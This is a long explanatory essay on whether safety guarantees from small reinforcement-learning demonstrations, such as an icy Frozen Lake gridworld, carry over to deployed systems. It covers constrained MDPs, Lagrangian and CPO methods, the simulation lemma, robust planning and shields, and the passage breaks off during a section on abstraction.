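# Whether small demonstrations of safe reinforcement learning transfer to realistic deployed environments

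## What a small demonstration is and what it would mean for it to transfer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some harm, such as collisions or drug overdoses, within a limit.

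Researchers do most of this work in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, described this as the norm but expected it to change, because some things, such as people, are hard to simulate. It has not changed much. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, still observe that policies for high-stakes systems are rarely trained in the environment where they will be deployed. So an engineer often has to judge whether a method is safe on a real robot from results in a small artificial world. Whether those results "transfer" depends on what the word means, and a very small artificial world is enough to show why.

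### An icy grid

Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* is a free practice environment set on a four-by-four grid of tiles. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right. It can choose left, right, up or down, but because the ice is slippery, the agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 1/3 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3. If a move would take it off the grid, it stays where it is. Four of the tiles are holes, and falling into one ends the episode (one run from start to finish).

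In a version with one rule changed, the holes become patches of weak ice, which the agent can cross at a cost of 1 per visit. In the map below, S is the start, F is firm ice, W is weak ice and G is the goal. Each arrow shows the direction the agent chooses on that tile.

```
S ←    F ↑    F ↑    F ↑
F ←    W ←    F ←    W
F ↑    F ↓    F ←    W
W      F →    F ↓    G
```

Without the costs, this is a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states (the tiles), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached the present state. The arrows are a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state.

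Adding a cost signal and a limit on it turns the MDP into a constrained MDP, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and give its standard objective, which for a single cost reads:

maximise J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over all the possible slides on the ice. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards and costs. On the grid γ = 1, so every visit to weak ice counts in full. The cost limit d might be 0.25, which allows an average of one visit to weak ice per four crossings.

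Several of the arrows deliberately point into a wall. On the start tile, the agent pushes left against the edge, so it either stays put or slides down along firm ice. The chance of a clean crossing comes from solving one equation per tile, which sets the chance there equal to the average of the chances at the three tiles where the agent may end up. The chance is 1 at the goal and 0 on weak ice. The solution at the start is 14/17, and no policy does better. The chance of touching weak ice at least once is therefore 3/17, about 0.176. After a touch, the agent slides to a tile from which the chance of another is again 3/17, so the expected number of visits is 3/17 + (3/17)² + … = 3/14, about 0.214, which is within the limit.

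### Three meanings of "safe"

Staying within that limit is a weaker property than most people would guess from the word "safe". *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint. Three ideas are enough here, and the grid policy fares differently under them.

| Meaning of "safe" | Requirement on the grid | Value for this policy | Result |
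|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost under a limit | average visits to weak ice ≤ 0.25 | 0.214 | passes |
| Probability of harm under a limit | chance of at least one visit ≤ 0.10 | 0.176 | fails |
| Harm never occurs | chance of at least one visit = 0 | 0.176 | fails |

No policy can reach the goal without risking weak ice. Every route passes through either the firm tile between two weak ones in the second row or the second tile of the third row. On the first of these tiles, every action has at least a 1 in 3 chance of sliding the agent onto weak ice. On the other, the only action without an immediate risk still leaves a 1 in 27 chance of reaching weak ice through the first tile within three moves. A policy that always chooses "up" does no harm, but it keeps the agent in the top row forever, with zero cost and zero reward.

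A tight enough limit on expected cost guarantees a limit on the probability of harm, but not the other way around. Wachi and colleagues point out that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to such states. With both limits at 0.2, however, the grid policy would meet the limit on probability (0.176) but exceed the limit on expected visits (0.214). Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this one-way relationship in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Training directly on the probability of harm tended to stall, possibly because the signal is so sparse, so they trained on a cumulative cost that implies the probability limit, up to a small error from discounting.

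An average can also hide large differences between runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes an MDP with a single decision: "left" earns reward, does one unit of damage and offers the same choice again, while "right" ends the episode. Suppose the limit is 10 units. An agent that picks "left" with probability 10/11 each time does exactly 10 units of damage on average, but exceeds 10 in about 35% of runs. To stay within 10 every time and still collect the reward, the agent has to pick "left" ten times and then "right". A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this because it cannot count earlier choices, so Castellano and colleagues add the remaining damage budget to the state.

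Expected-cost guarantees in this field are often said to hold "with high probability", which can be misread as a claim about each run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusually explicit that the probability is over the randomness of learning. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm selects for execution has an expected cost within the limit, though any single run of such a policy may still exceed it.

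### Two ways to build a prototype

The most common form of constrained learning improves a policy from sampled experience while penalizing each unit of cost, and it raises the penalty whenever the average cost is over the limit. Ray and colleagues proposed making this the standard approach to safe exploration and published an accompanying set of simulated test tasks, Safety Gym.

Controller synthesis takes a model of the system and a specification (a precise statement of what the system must do or never do) and computes a controller that provably meets the specification in that model. The field calls such a controller "correct-by-construction", a term used in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024). When the model is probabilistic, the typical guarantee is that the controlled system meets the specification with probability at least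 1 − ε. Specifications can be much more complex than "avoid these tiles". *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) handles requirements with nested probabilities, such as staying, with a given probability, in states from which a second safety requirement holds with its own probability. The same methods can also produce a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions proposed by another policy.

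The grid is small enough for either approach. It has 16 states and 4 actions, so the CMDP can be written as a linear program with 64 unknowns, which a laptop solves at once. The Farama Foundation's *Toy Text* page recommends such environments for debugging implementations, and a good result on the grid is decent evidence that the algorithm and its code work as the mathematics implies. But both approaches take the model as an input. Synthesis uses the transition probabilities directly, and constrained learning usually samples from a simulator that contains them.

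### Three claims about transfer

A claim that a safe-learning result "transfers" may mean that the trained policy works in the new setting, that the method produces a good policy when applied from scratch there, or that the guarantee proved in the training model still holds. One of these can be true while another is false, even on the grid.

*Frozen Lake* has a setting that turns off the slipperiness. Without slipping, the task is easier, but the policy in the map becomes useless. It pushes left against the edge on its first move and stays there forever. The method still works, since running the same computation on the new ice finds a six-move route around the weak tiles. The old policy's guarantee on cost also still holds, but this is no help, because the agent avoids weak ice only by never moving.

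Suppose instead that the ice is slightly worse, so that the agent slides backwards with probability 0.1 and goes in each of the other three directions with probability 0.3. The policy in the map now touches weak ice on about 90% of attempts, up from 18%, and its expected cost is at least 0.9, more than three times the limit. This happens because the policy avoids weak ice by facing the agent away from it, and the original model assumed that the agent never slides backwards. The original calculation was correct under that assumption.

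Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. Showing that a policy transfers requires running the same policy, unchanged, in the deployed environment and measuring both reward and cost. Success in the simulator is not enough. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) shows this with a five-state MDP in which the shortest path in simulation passes through a state that is unrecoverable in the real environment, so the best policy in simulation fails completely in reality. The example proves that this failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs with real simulators.

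Evidence for the method has to come from repeated training in a range of environments, not from a single successful robot. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) did this by training two leading algorithms of the time on simulated tasks with added delays, noise and other complications. When several complications were combined, performance fell quickly, even at mild settings. The algorithms and figures are now dated, but the study's design is the right one for this question.

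The guarantee is the hardest of the three to carry over. Either the theorem's assumptions must hold in the deployed environment, or someone must derive a new bound from data collected there. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, which is evidence that those policies transferred. But they report that the experiments did not meet some of their theorems' assumptions, including the required number of simulated runs per update. Even if the experiments had met every assumption, the bound would have applied to the simulator that supplied the runs, not the physical robots. Tangri and Calliess make a related objection that when a method trains against a set of possible simulators, its guarantee covers the training procedure but not a particular policy in a particular environment.

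### How a deployed environment differs from the grid

Formal treatments of the sim-to-real gap tend to define it narrowly. In *SPiDR* (2025), a method for safe transfer without real-world training, the real environment has the same states, actions, rewards and costs as the simulated one, and only the transition probabilities differ. Tangri and Calliess also let the starting conditions vary. These definitions are a sensible way to get a theorem, but they leave out many of the differences between a gridworld and a deployed system.

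- The dynamics are unknown. *Frozen Lake* reports the transition probability along with every move. Real systems do not, and *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that there is rarely a good simulator either.
- Some of the state is hidden. On the grid the agent always knows its tile. A recommender system, in an example from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, may not know whether the user even saw the recommendation. Since a policy maps states to actions, it is then acting partly on a guess.
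- Sensors are noisy and signals arrive late. The effects of a medical treatment may take hours or months to appear, and by then the policy has made many more decisions.
- Other agents are present. Yin and colleagues give the case of a robot working among people who move about freely. Their survey treats such people as an uncertain disturbance and leaves aside most cases in which the others have goals of their own.
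- The environment drifts. Parts wear out and users change their habits, so transition probabilities that were accurate at launch may be wrong a year later.
- There are no resets. In the original game, an agent that falls through the ice simply starts again. Wachi and colleagues note that conventional algorithms assume every state is reachable from every other, which is false wherever an agent cannot recover from a catastrophe. Often there is also only one copy of the real system to learn on.
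- Some costs are missing from the model, because nobody thought to write them down.

Missing costs are the most awkward of the seven items because they make the measurement itself wrong, while the other six can at least show up as unexpected cost. Suppose the first tile of the third row is also weak and nobody marked it. The policy in the map cannot reach the goal without stepping on that tile, so harm now occurs on every crossing, but the recorded expected cost is still 0.214, well under the limit.

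## What constrained learning guarantees when the model is wrong

Even if the designers have written down every cost that matters, a policy from constrained learning can exceed its cost limit in the training environment, because the usual guarantees are weaker than they look. It can also stay within the limit there and exceed it after deployment, because the transition probabilities differ.

### Raising a penalty until the cost fits

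The penalty-based form of constrained learning, called a Lagrangian method, turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. If λ is the penalty per unit of cost, each round has three steps:

1. Improve the policy on the penalized reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected total cost, C(π).
3. Replace λ with λ + α(C(π) − d), or with 0 if that number is negative. Here d is the cost limit and α is a small step size.

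The penalty therefore rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the penalty for violating the constraint.

Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between a shortcut, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a detour, with reward 0.6 and no cost. The cost limit is 0.25, λ starts at 0 and α is 0.1. The shortcut has the higher reward after subtracting λ times the cost as long as λ is below 0.4, so the agent takes it for six rounds while λ climbs to 0.45. In all six rounds, its cost is four times the limit. The agent then switches to the detour, and λ falls slowly until the shortcut scores higher again. After that, the agent takes the shortcut in one round out of four. The average cost over those later rounds is 0.25, but each round's policy has a cost of either 1 or 0. The best single policy picks the shortcut at random a quarter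 of the time. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Altman with the general result that the optimal policy in a CMDP may have to randomize in this way.

Under a condition called strong duality, the right penalty recovers the best reward available within the limit. But *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out that this kind of penalty method guarantees that the policy stays within the limit only at convergence. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update. Its cost then rose faster than the penalty could adjust. Starting the penalty at 1,000 kept the cost down in simpler tasks but could substantially reduce the reward.

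This matters a great deal if the agent learns on the real machine, but little if all the training takes place in a simulator and only the final policy is deployed.

### Limiting each update

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep the intermediate policies close to the limit as well. At each update, the algorithm runs the current policy and uses the results to estimate how much more or less reward and cost each action would bring than the policy's average. It then searches for the new policy with the highest predicted reward, under two conditions. The predicted cost must be within d, and the new policy's action probabilities must differ from the old ones by at most δ on average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). The second condition is necessary because the predictions rely on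 the states that the old policy visited, and a very different policy would visit other states.

The predictions can still be wrong, and Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the damage:

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · A / (1−γ)²

Here A is the largest change, across all states, in expected future cost when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest. If γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and A = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. By comparison, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 100. With the same γ and A, δ would have to be about 0.0000005 to guarantee an excess below 1. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably keeps every policy within the limit, but they replaced it with CPO because the provably safe update's steps would be too small in practice.

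The bound holds for any class of policies, including neural networks, but it assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly, using exact averages. For a network with thousands of parameters, CPO replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and estimates every average from a finite number of runs. It then checks the proposed policy against those same estimates. An update can therefore exceed the cost limit, in which case CPO takes a recovery step that reduces the cost without regard to the reward. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by including in the cost the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In their tests, this almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

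Those tests were encouraging because CPO held the cost near the limit in every task. Tangri and Calliess got a less encouraging result when they let CPO learn directly in the environments where they measured its safety (simulated stand-ins for real ones), so there was no sim-to-real gap. CPO reached the highest reward of the four methods they compared but frequently deployed policies that exceeded the limit. They note that CPO bounds only the size of the violation at each update, so in theory every policy it produces could violate the limit.

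For both methods, C(π) is the cost in the environment that generated the runs. Even with unlimited samples and perfect convergence, training in a simulator guarantees that the policy stays within the cost limit only in that simulator.

### How far the real cost can be from the simulated one

The standard bound on this difference is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They were studying an agent that builds its own model of an unknown environment, and they needed to know how accurate the model had to be before the agent could rely on its predictions. The number of visits they required to each state grows with the inverse fourth power of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many visits.

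Current work uses a simpler form. For costs, Tangri and Calliess write it as follows, with small changes of notation:

|C(π) − C̃(π)| ≤ cₘₐₓ/(1−γ) × (ε₀ + γ·εT/(1−γ))

- C(π) is the expected discounted cost of the policy in the deployed environment, and C̃(π) is the expected discounted cost of the same policy in the training model.
- cₘₐₓ is the highest possible cost of a single step. The lowest is 0.
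- γ is the discount factor for costs.
- ε₀ is the distance between the two distributions of starting states. The distance here is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.
- εT is a single symbol for the total variation distance between the two distributions of next states, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the training model, with later visits discounted.

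The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice in the second term. With γ = 0.99 it equals 100, roughly the number of steps before discounting makes the rest negligible. One factor reflects the number of steps at which the real environment can depart from the simulator, and the other reflects the cost that can still follow once it has.

With γ = 0.99, cₘₐₓ = 1, identical starting states (ε₀ = 0) and a one percent error in the transitions (εT = 0.01), the bound is 100 × (0.99 × 0.01/0.01) = 99. The largest possible cost is 100, so the bound is almost uninformative. A policy with a simulated cost of 0 could have a real cost as high as 99. To bring the bound under 1, εT has to be below 1/9,900, or about 0.0001. An error that small is hard to detect. A dangerous transition with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step has a 37% chance of never occurring in 10,000 steps of real operation.

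A small model error can cause a large error in predicted cost, so loose mathematics alone doesn't explain the weak guarantee. Suppose a machine always runs normally in the simulator, at no cost, but in reality has a 1% chance at each step of entering a permanent bad state that costs 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bad state has a total cost of 100. The simulated cost is 0, while the true cost V satisfies V = 0.99 × (0.99V + 0.01 × 100), which gives about 49.7. A one percent error in the transitions can therefore give a policy with no simulated cost about half the maximum possible cost in reality, and further training in that simulator would not reveal the problem.

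The classical bound gives 99 rather than 49.7 because its proof overcounts, as Lobel and Parr (2024) showed in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The proof allows a new error at every step, even for runs that have already gone wrong, so over many steps the errors can add up to a probability greater than 1. Lobel and Parr derived a bound that avoids this overcounting when the transition error is at most a fixed amount in every state. Their bound gives 49.7 for the example, so the two-state machine is exactly the worst case. They used essentially the same construction to prove that the bound cannot be improved.

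In the version with averages, the true cost can even reach 99. Suppose the simulator is perfect except in the starting state, where it is completely wrong because the real first step always leads to the permanent bad state. If the policy never returns to the starting state in the simulator, that state has a weight of only 1 − γ = 0.01 in the average. The average error εT is therefore still 0.01, although the true cost is 99.

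Lobel and Parr's bound also shows that errors in the transitions are much more dangerous than errors in the costs. If the simulator has the right dynamics but misstates the cost of each step by up to 0.01, the total cost is off by at most 1. The same numerical error in the transitions can change the total by 49.7, because a wrong transition affects everything that comes after it. The tighter bound barely relaxes the accuracy requirement, since the transition error must still be about 0.0001 to keep the difference under 1.

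The lemma's bound averages the simulator's error over the states that the policy visits in the simulator, so a simulator that is inaccurate in some region does no harm to a policy that stays away from it. This is a good reason to steer policies towards well-modelled states, as *SPiDR* does by adding a cost penalty wherever its randomized simulators disagree. The bound also covers errors in both directions, but only a simulator that underestimates danger threatens safety, since exaggerating it just leads to a policy that earns less reward than it could.

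In principle, the lemma can extend a guarantee from simulation to the real environment. If the simulated cost plus the bound is within the limit d, the real cost is too. But with a limit of 25 and a bound of 99, the simulated cost would have to be negative to meet this condition.

### Planning for every model in a set

Instead of training in one model and adding a margin, designers can require the limit to hold in many models at once. This is a robust CMDP. It has a nominal model, which is the best available estimate of the transition probabilities, and an uncertainty set U, which usually contains every model within some distance of the nominal one. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) gives the objective, which in terms of rewards reads:

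maximise the lowest J(π, P) over all P in U

subject to the highest C(π, P) over all P in U being at most d

J(π, P) and C(π, P) are the expected reward and cost of policy π if P is the true model. If the true model is in U and the computation is exact, the policy's expected cost is within its limit in the deployed environment, even if the designers don't know which model is the true one. Neither the Lagrangian method nor CPO offers this guarantee about deployment.

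Planning for the worst case in U makes the policy more cautious. Suppose the machine has a cost limit of 25, and its designers don't know the chance per step of entering the permanent bad state. If U includes chances of up to 0.3%, the worst-case cost is 22.9 and the machine may run. Above about 0.34%, the worst-case cost exceeds the limit. If the designers include 1% to be safe, no policy that keeps the machine running is acceptable, and the only solution is to switch it off, if that is an available action.

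Most of the theory uses "rectangular" sets of models, in which the worst case can be different for every combination of state and action. This makes the calculation easier, but it makes the resulting policy even more cautious, because the set includes combinations of errors that no physical fault would produce. For example, a worn tyre changes the grip in every corner in a related way, but a rectangular set also contains models with too little grip in left turns and too much in right turns.

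Allowing for model error also takes more computation, and how much depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) studies the version without a cost limit. For rectangular sets that restrict either the sum of the errors in the transition probabilities or the largest single error, a standard algorithm finds the solution in a number of operations that grows polynomially with the size of the model. Asadi proved hardness results for several other natural measures of distance.

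Adding the cost limit makes the problem harder, because strong duality may fail, and Lagrangian methods are then no longer justified. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) proposes an algorithm that does not rely on strong duality. The number of samples it needs grows with the fourth power of the desired accuracy, and further iterations do not remove an error that depends on the size of the uncertainty set. The method in *Efficient Policy Optimization* assumes a routine that can compute the worst-case cost of any given policy, and computing that cost is a large part of the difficulty.

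For continuous systems such as robots, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the worst-case problem as intractable and instead uses a finite sample of plausible models. The policy must satisfy a tightened limit in all of them. The guarantee depends on drawing enough models for at least one to be close to the truth, and the number required by the paper's formula grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten variables, a 5% chance of failure and a bound of 2 on the simulator's error (in the paper's units), the formula requires more than a billion models. Far fewer were sufficient in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover that result.

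Now suppose the true model is outside the set. The designers assume the chance is at most 0.3%, compute a worst-case cost of 22.9 and approve the policy. The true chance is 1% and the true cost is 49.7, twice the limit. The computation was correct, and nothing in its output would have warned them. Collecting data can reduce the statistical error in the probabilities the designers thought to estimate, but it helps less with a kind of failure the model leaves out entirely. A set built around the nominal model tends to have the same omissions.

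The guarantee in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the true dynamics are within a known distance of the prior model, and that at least one policy is safe for every model within that distance. The paper argues that some such assumption is unavoidable, since nobody can certify a policy as safe in a completely unknown system. Tangri and Calliess avoid assumptions about the simulator's accuracy by testing each policy on data from the deployed environment, but their method needs a policy that is already operating there safely.

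### When feedback corrects the error

A common-sense objection is that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic. A policy observes the state at every step, so it can detect and respond to problems it didn't predict, much as a driver corrects for an unexpected gust of wind.

The reply is correct when the policy can get out of the bad state. Suppose the machine still has a 1% chance per step of entering the bad state, and the simulator still leaves this out, but the machine now also has some chance at each step of returning to normal.

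| Chance of recovery per step | Average stay in the bad state | True cost (simulated cost: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 steps | 1.9 |
| 10% | 10 steps | 8.3 |
| 1% | 100 steps | 33.2 |
| 0 | permanent | 49.7 |

The simulator's error and the classical bound of 99 are the same in every row. With quick recovery, the bound is about fifty times too high, and a designer who relied on it would reject a good policy. Errors that a system recovers from quickly are common in practice. A walking robot that slips a little more than expected can often take another step, so its policy may tolerate a crude simulator far better than the lemma implies.

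But recovery depends partly on the policy. The machine can recover only if its sensors show that it is in the bad state, some action leads out of that state, and the policy chooses that action. A policy from a simulator in which the bad state never occurs was never trained to recover from it, so it may be much less likely to recover than a policy that was. This is a reason to include failures in the simulator deliberately, even when their probabilities are guesses.

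Feedback can prevent irreversible harm only if there are warning signs that the policy has learned to respond to. It cannot repair a collision or a fatal dose. These are the cases in the last row of the table, where Lobel and Parr's bound equals the true cost, so it is not pessimistic.

The last row counts the cost of the same disaster at every step, which could be seen as an exaggeration. If the disaster instead has a cost of 1, counted once, and ends the run, the true cost is about 0.50, which is the discounted probability of disaster. The corresponding version of the lemma gives a bound of 0.99, against a maximum of 1. This bound is as uninformative as the one in the last row, and the disaster is equally likely.

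Kearns and Singh found the same distinction in their work on learning. An agent can make up for its "youthful mistakes" when success is measured by long-run average reward and each policy's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts. When rewards are discounted, early losses cannot be made up this way because they count the most. For that case, Kearns and Singh guaranteed only that the agent would end up with a policy close to the best possible from the state it had reached by then. By this standard, a robot that breaks its arm while learning still succeeds if its final policy is close to the best possible with a broken arm.

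## What a controller or shield computed from a model guarantees

Unlike constrained learning, a shield checks each action just before the agent carries it out, so it can stop a badly trained policy from doing harm, even at the start of training. But the shield's list of forbidden actions comes from a model, and an error in the model can leave a dangerous action off the list.

### Computing a shield for the icy grid

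Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard calculation:

1. Write the specification. On the icy grid, it could be "never touch weak ice".
2. Build an MDP of everything that matters for safety. Here that is just the agent's tile and the way it slides. The rewards can be left out.
3. For each state and action, find the lowest probability of later harm that is still achievable after that action.
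4. Block every action for which this probability is above a chosen threshold.

The third step works backwards from the harm. Give each weak tile the value 1 and every other tile the value 0. Then, for each firm tile and each action, average the values of the three tiles where the agent may end up, and keep the lowest of the four averages as the tile's new value. After one round, the firm tile between two weak ones in the second row has the value 1/3. After two rounds, the tile below it has 1/9, and after three, the second tile of the third row has 1/27. These are the lowest achievable chances of harm within one, two and three moves. With more rounds, the values settle at:

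```
0%      0%      0%      0%
3.6%    weak    39.3%   weak
7.1%    10.7%   17.9%   weak
weak    7.1%    3.6%    goal
```

The top row has the value 0 because "up" is always safe there. One more round of averaging gives the numbers for individual actions. On four of the tiles they are:

| Tile | Left | Down | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Top row, third tile | 13.1% | 13.1% | 13.1% | 0% |
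| Second row, first tile | 3.6% | 36.9% | 35.7% | 34.5% |
| Third row, second tile | 38.1% | 10.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |

With a threshold of 10%, the shield allows every action at the start, only "up" on the third tile of the top row, and only "left" on the first tile of the second row. On the second tile of the third row, it blocks every action. Designers have to decide in advance what the agent does in such a state. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest either a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available, which on this tile is "down".

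The same numbers also define a controller that takes the safest action on every tile. This controller would stay in the top row forever, so a useful specification for controller synthesis has to include reaching the goal as well as avoiding harm.

### When the model has the wrong probabilities

Suppose that in the model an action makes a robot slip off a ledge 5% of the time, but the true figure is 15%. A shield with a 10% threshold allows the action, although it would have blocked the action if the model had used the true figure. This kind of shield checks each action against a stored number and does not learn from the falls, so the mistake persists at run time. Koenighofer and colleagues state that a shield's correctness depends on its model, and that if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it.

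A threshold of zero avoids this problem. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to unavoidable danger, however unlikely. Computing the shield requires knowing only which outcomes are possible, so the allowed actions on the grid would be the same whether the agent slid sideways on 10% of its moves or 90%.

But the list of possible outcomes has to be complete. On the worse ice from the first section, the agent also slides backwards 10% of the time. From two of the four tiles in the top row, choosing "up", which the shield rated as perfectly safe, now has a 10% chance of sending the agent straight onto weak ice.

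On the grid, the zero threshold also allows only "up" at the start, and the agent never reaches the goal. Whether this restriction is acceptable depends on the task. In one of Koenighofer and colleagues' demonstrations, a simulated delivery drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone, which the shield's model represented as trying to collide with it. The shielded agent never crashed during training and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. In another, wind pushed the drone off course with a probability of 5%, and a zero threshold forced it to take the long way round a building. Thresholds of 3% and 5% let it fly between the buildings, and it earned more reward than with a zero threshold or no shield. In both demonstrations, the shield's model described the same simulated grid in which the drone flew, so they show what a shield can do when its model is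 right.

### A limit on each action is not a limit on the run

Even with a perfect model, a shield that applies a 10% risk threshold to each action can allow harm in more than 10% of runs. If an agent takes 20 actions that each carry an independent 5% risk, the shield approves all of them, and the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the model estimates 5% but the true risk is 15%, the shield still approves all 20 actions, and the chance rises to 96%.

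This happens on the grid too. The policy in the first section's map touches weak ice in 17.6% of runs, yet the 10% shield changes none of its moves. On every tile, the policy already picks either an allowed action or, where the shield allows none, the safest one. With a threshold of 15%, the shield also lets the agent choose "down" on the third tile of the top row, at a rated risk of 13.1%. An agent that does this every time, and otherwise always makes the safest move, touches weak ice in 70% of runs. The 13.1% figure is correct only if the agent makes the safest moves from then on, but this agent takes the same risk again whenever it returns to that tile.

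Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, illustrate it with a small example, and accept it as a trade-off. A shield that remembered earlier risks could enforce a risk limit over the whole run, but it would be harder to compute and more conservative. It would also restrict the agent because of past risks that had caused no harm.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield cannot always enforce a limit on the probability of harm without interfering with policies that are within the limit. The proof needs only five states. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with one door that leads to certain harm and another that leads to safety, and the limit on harm is 50%. A policy that takes the harmful door only in the first room is within the limit, and so is one that takes it only in the second. A third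 policy takes it in both rooms and does harm every time. When an agent in the first room reaches for the harmful door, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. If the shield allows the harmful door in both rooms, it fails to enforce the limit, because it also allows the third policy. If it blocks that door in either room, it interferes with one of the two acceptable policies.

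Heck and colleagues showed that an example like this exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0, the conflict disappears, and a classical shield prevents all harm without interfering with any harmless policy.

Under the theorem, a shield can enforce a limit on the whole run, but it must then block some acceptable policies. Heck and colleagues built several such shields, which use the history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions. One version starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds permissions one at a time from a log of past behaviour. It keeps each addition only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows is still within the limit.

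In their tests, the difference between shields was sometimes large. In a model of a device that serves requests on a limited battery, a greedy agent without a shield came to harm with a probability of 47.9%. With the limit on that probability set at 1%, a per-action shield allowed everything the agent did and left the probability unchanged. The history-based shield reduced it to 1.0% while allowing 79% of the agent's actions. A classical shield allowed 77% with no harm, so the history-based shield offered little advantage in this case. In a drone model with a limit of 20%, however, the history-based shield allowed 66% of the greedy agent's actions, while the classical shield allowed only 21%.

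Heck and colleagues found that adding permissions to a shield during a run can allow unsafe policies, even if every version of the shield is safe on its own. They therefore update their online shield only between runs.

A history-based shield can keep the accumulated risk of a run under a limit, but it does not correct errors in the model. If the limit is 10% and the model assigns a 5% risk to each of two actions, the shield can allow both, for a total risk of 9.75%. If the true risk of each action is 15%, the total is 27.75%. Heck and colleagues assume full knowledge of the MDP, which rules out this kind of error.

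### Why the calculation outgrows the computer

The grid has 16 states. A real machine has continuous variables such as speed and angle, and the simplest way to get a finite model is to divide each variable's range into bins. Ten bins for each of 5 variables give 100,000 states. Describing the position, orientation and motion of a single rigid drone takes 12 variables, and ten bins for each give a trillion states. Storing one eight-byte number per state would then take 8 terabytes. Even so, if the drone's working area is 100 metres wide, each bin covers 10 metres, which is too coarse for avoiding a lamp post.

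The algorithms' running time grows only linearly with the number of states, actions and steps, according to Koenighofer and colleagues, who report shields for models with billions of states. Heck and colleagues needed less than a second for the basic calculation on their largest model, which has about 87,000 states. But each additional variable multiplies the number of states by ten. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of the exact method for continuous systems at about six variables.

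Researchers have several ways around the limit. Each of them adds an assumption that a deployed environment can break.

**Abstraction** makes the model smaller by dropping variables or merging states. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone whose shield can ignore the temperature and the delivery address. Abstraction adds the assumption that whatever the designers dropped has no effect on safety, which is false if the temperature weakens the drone's battery.

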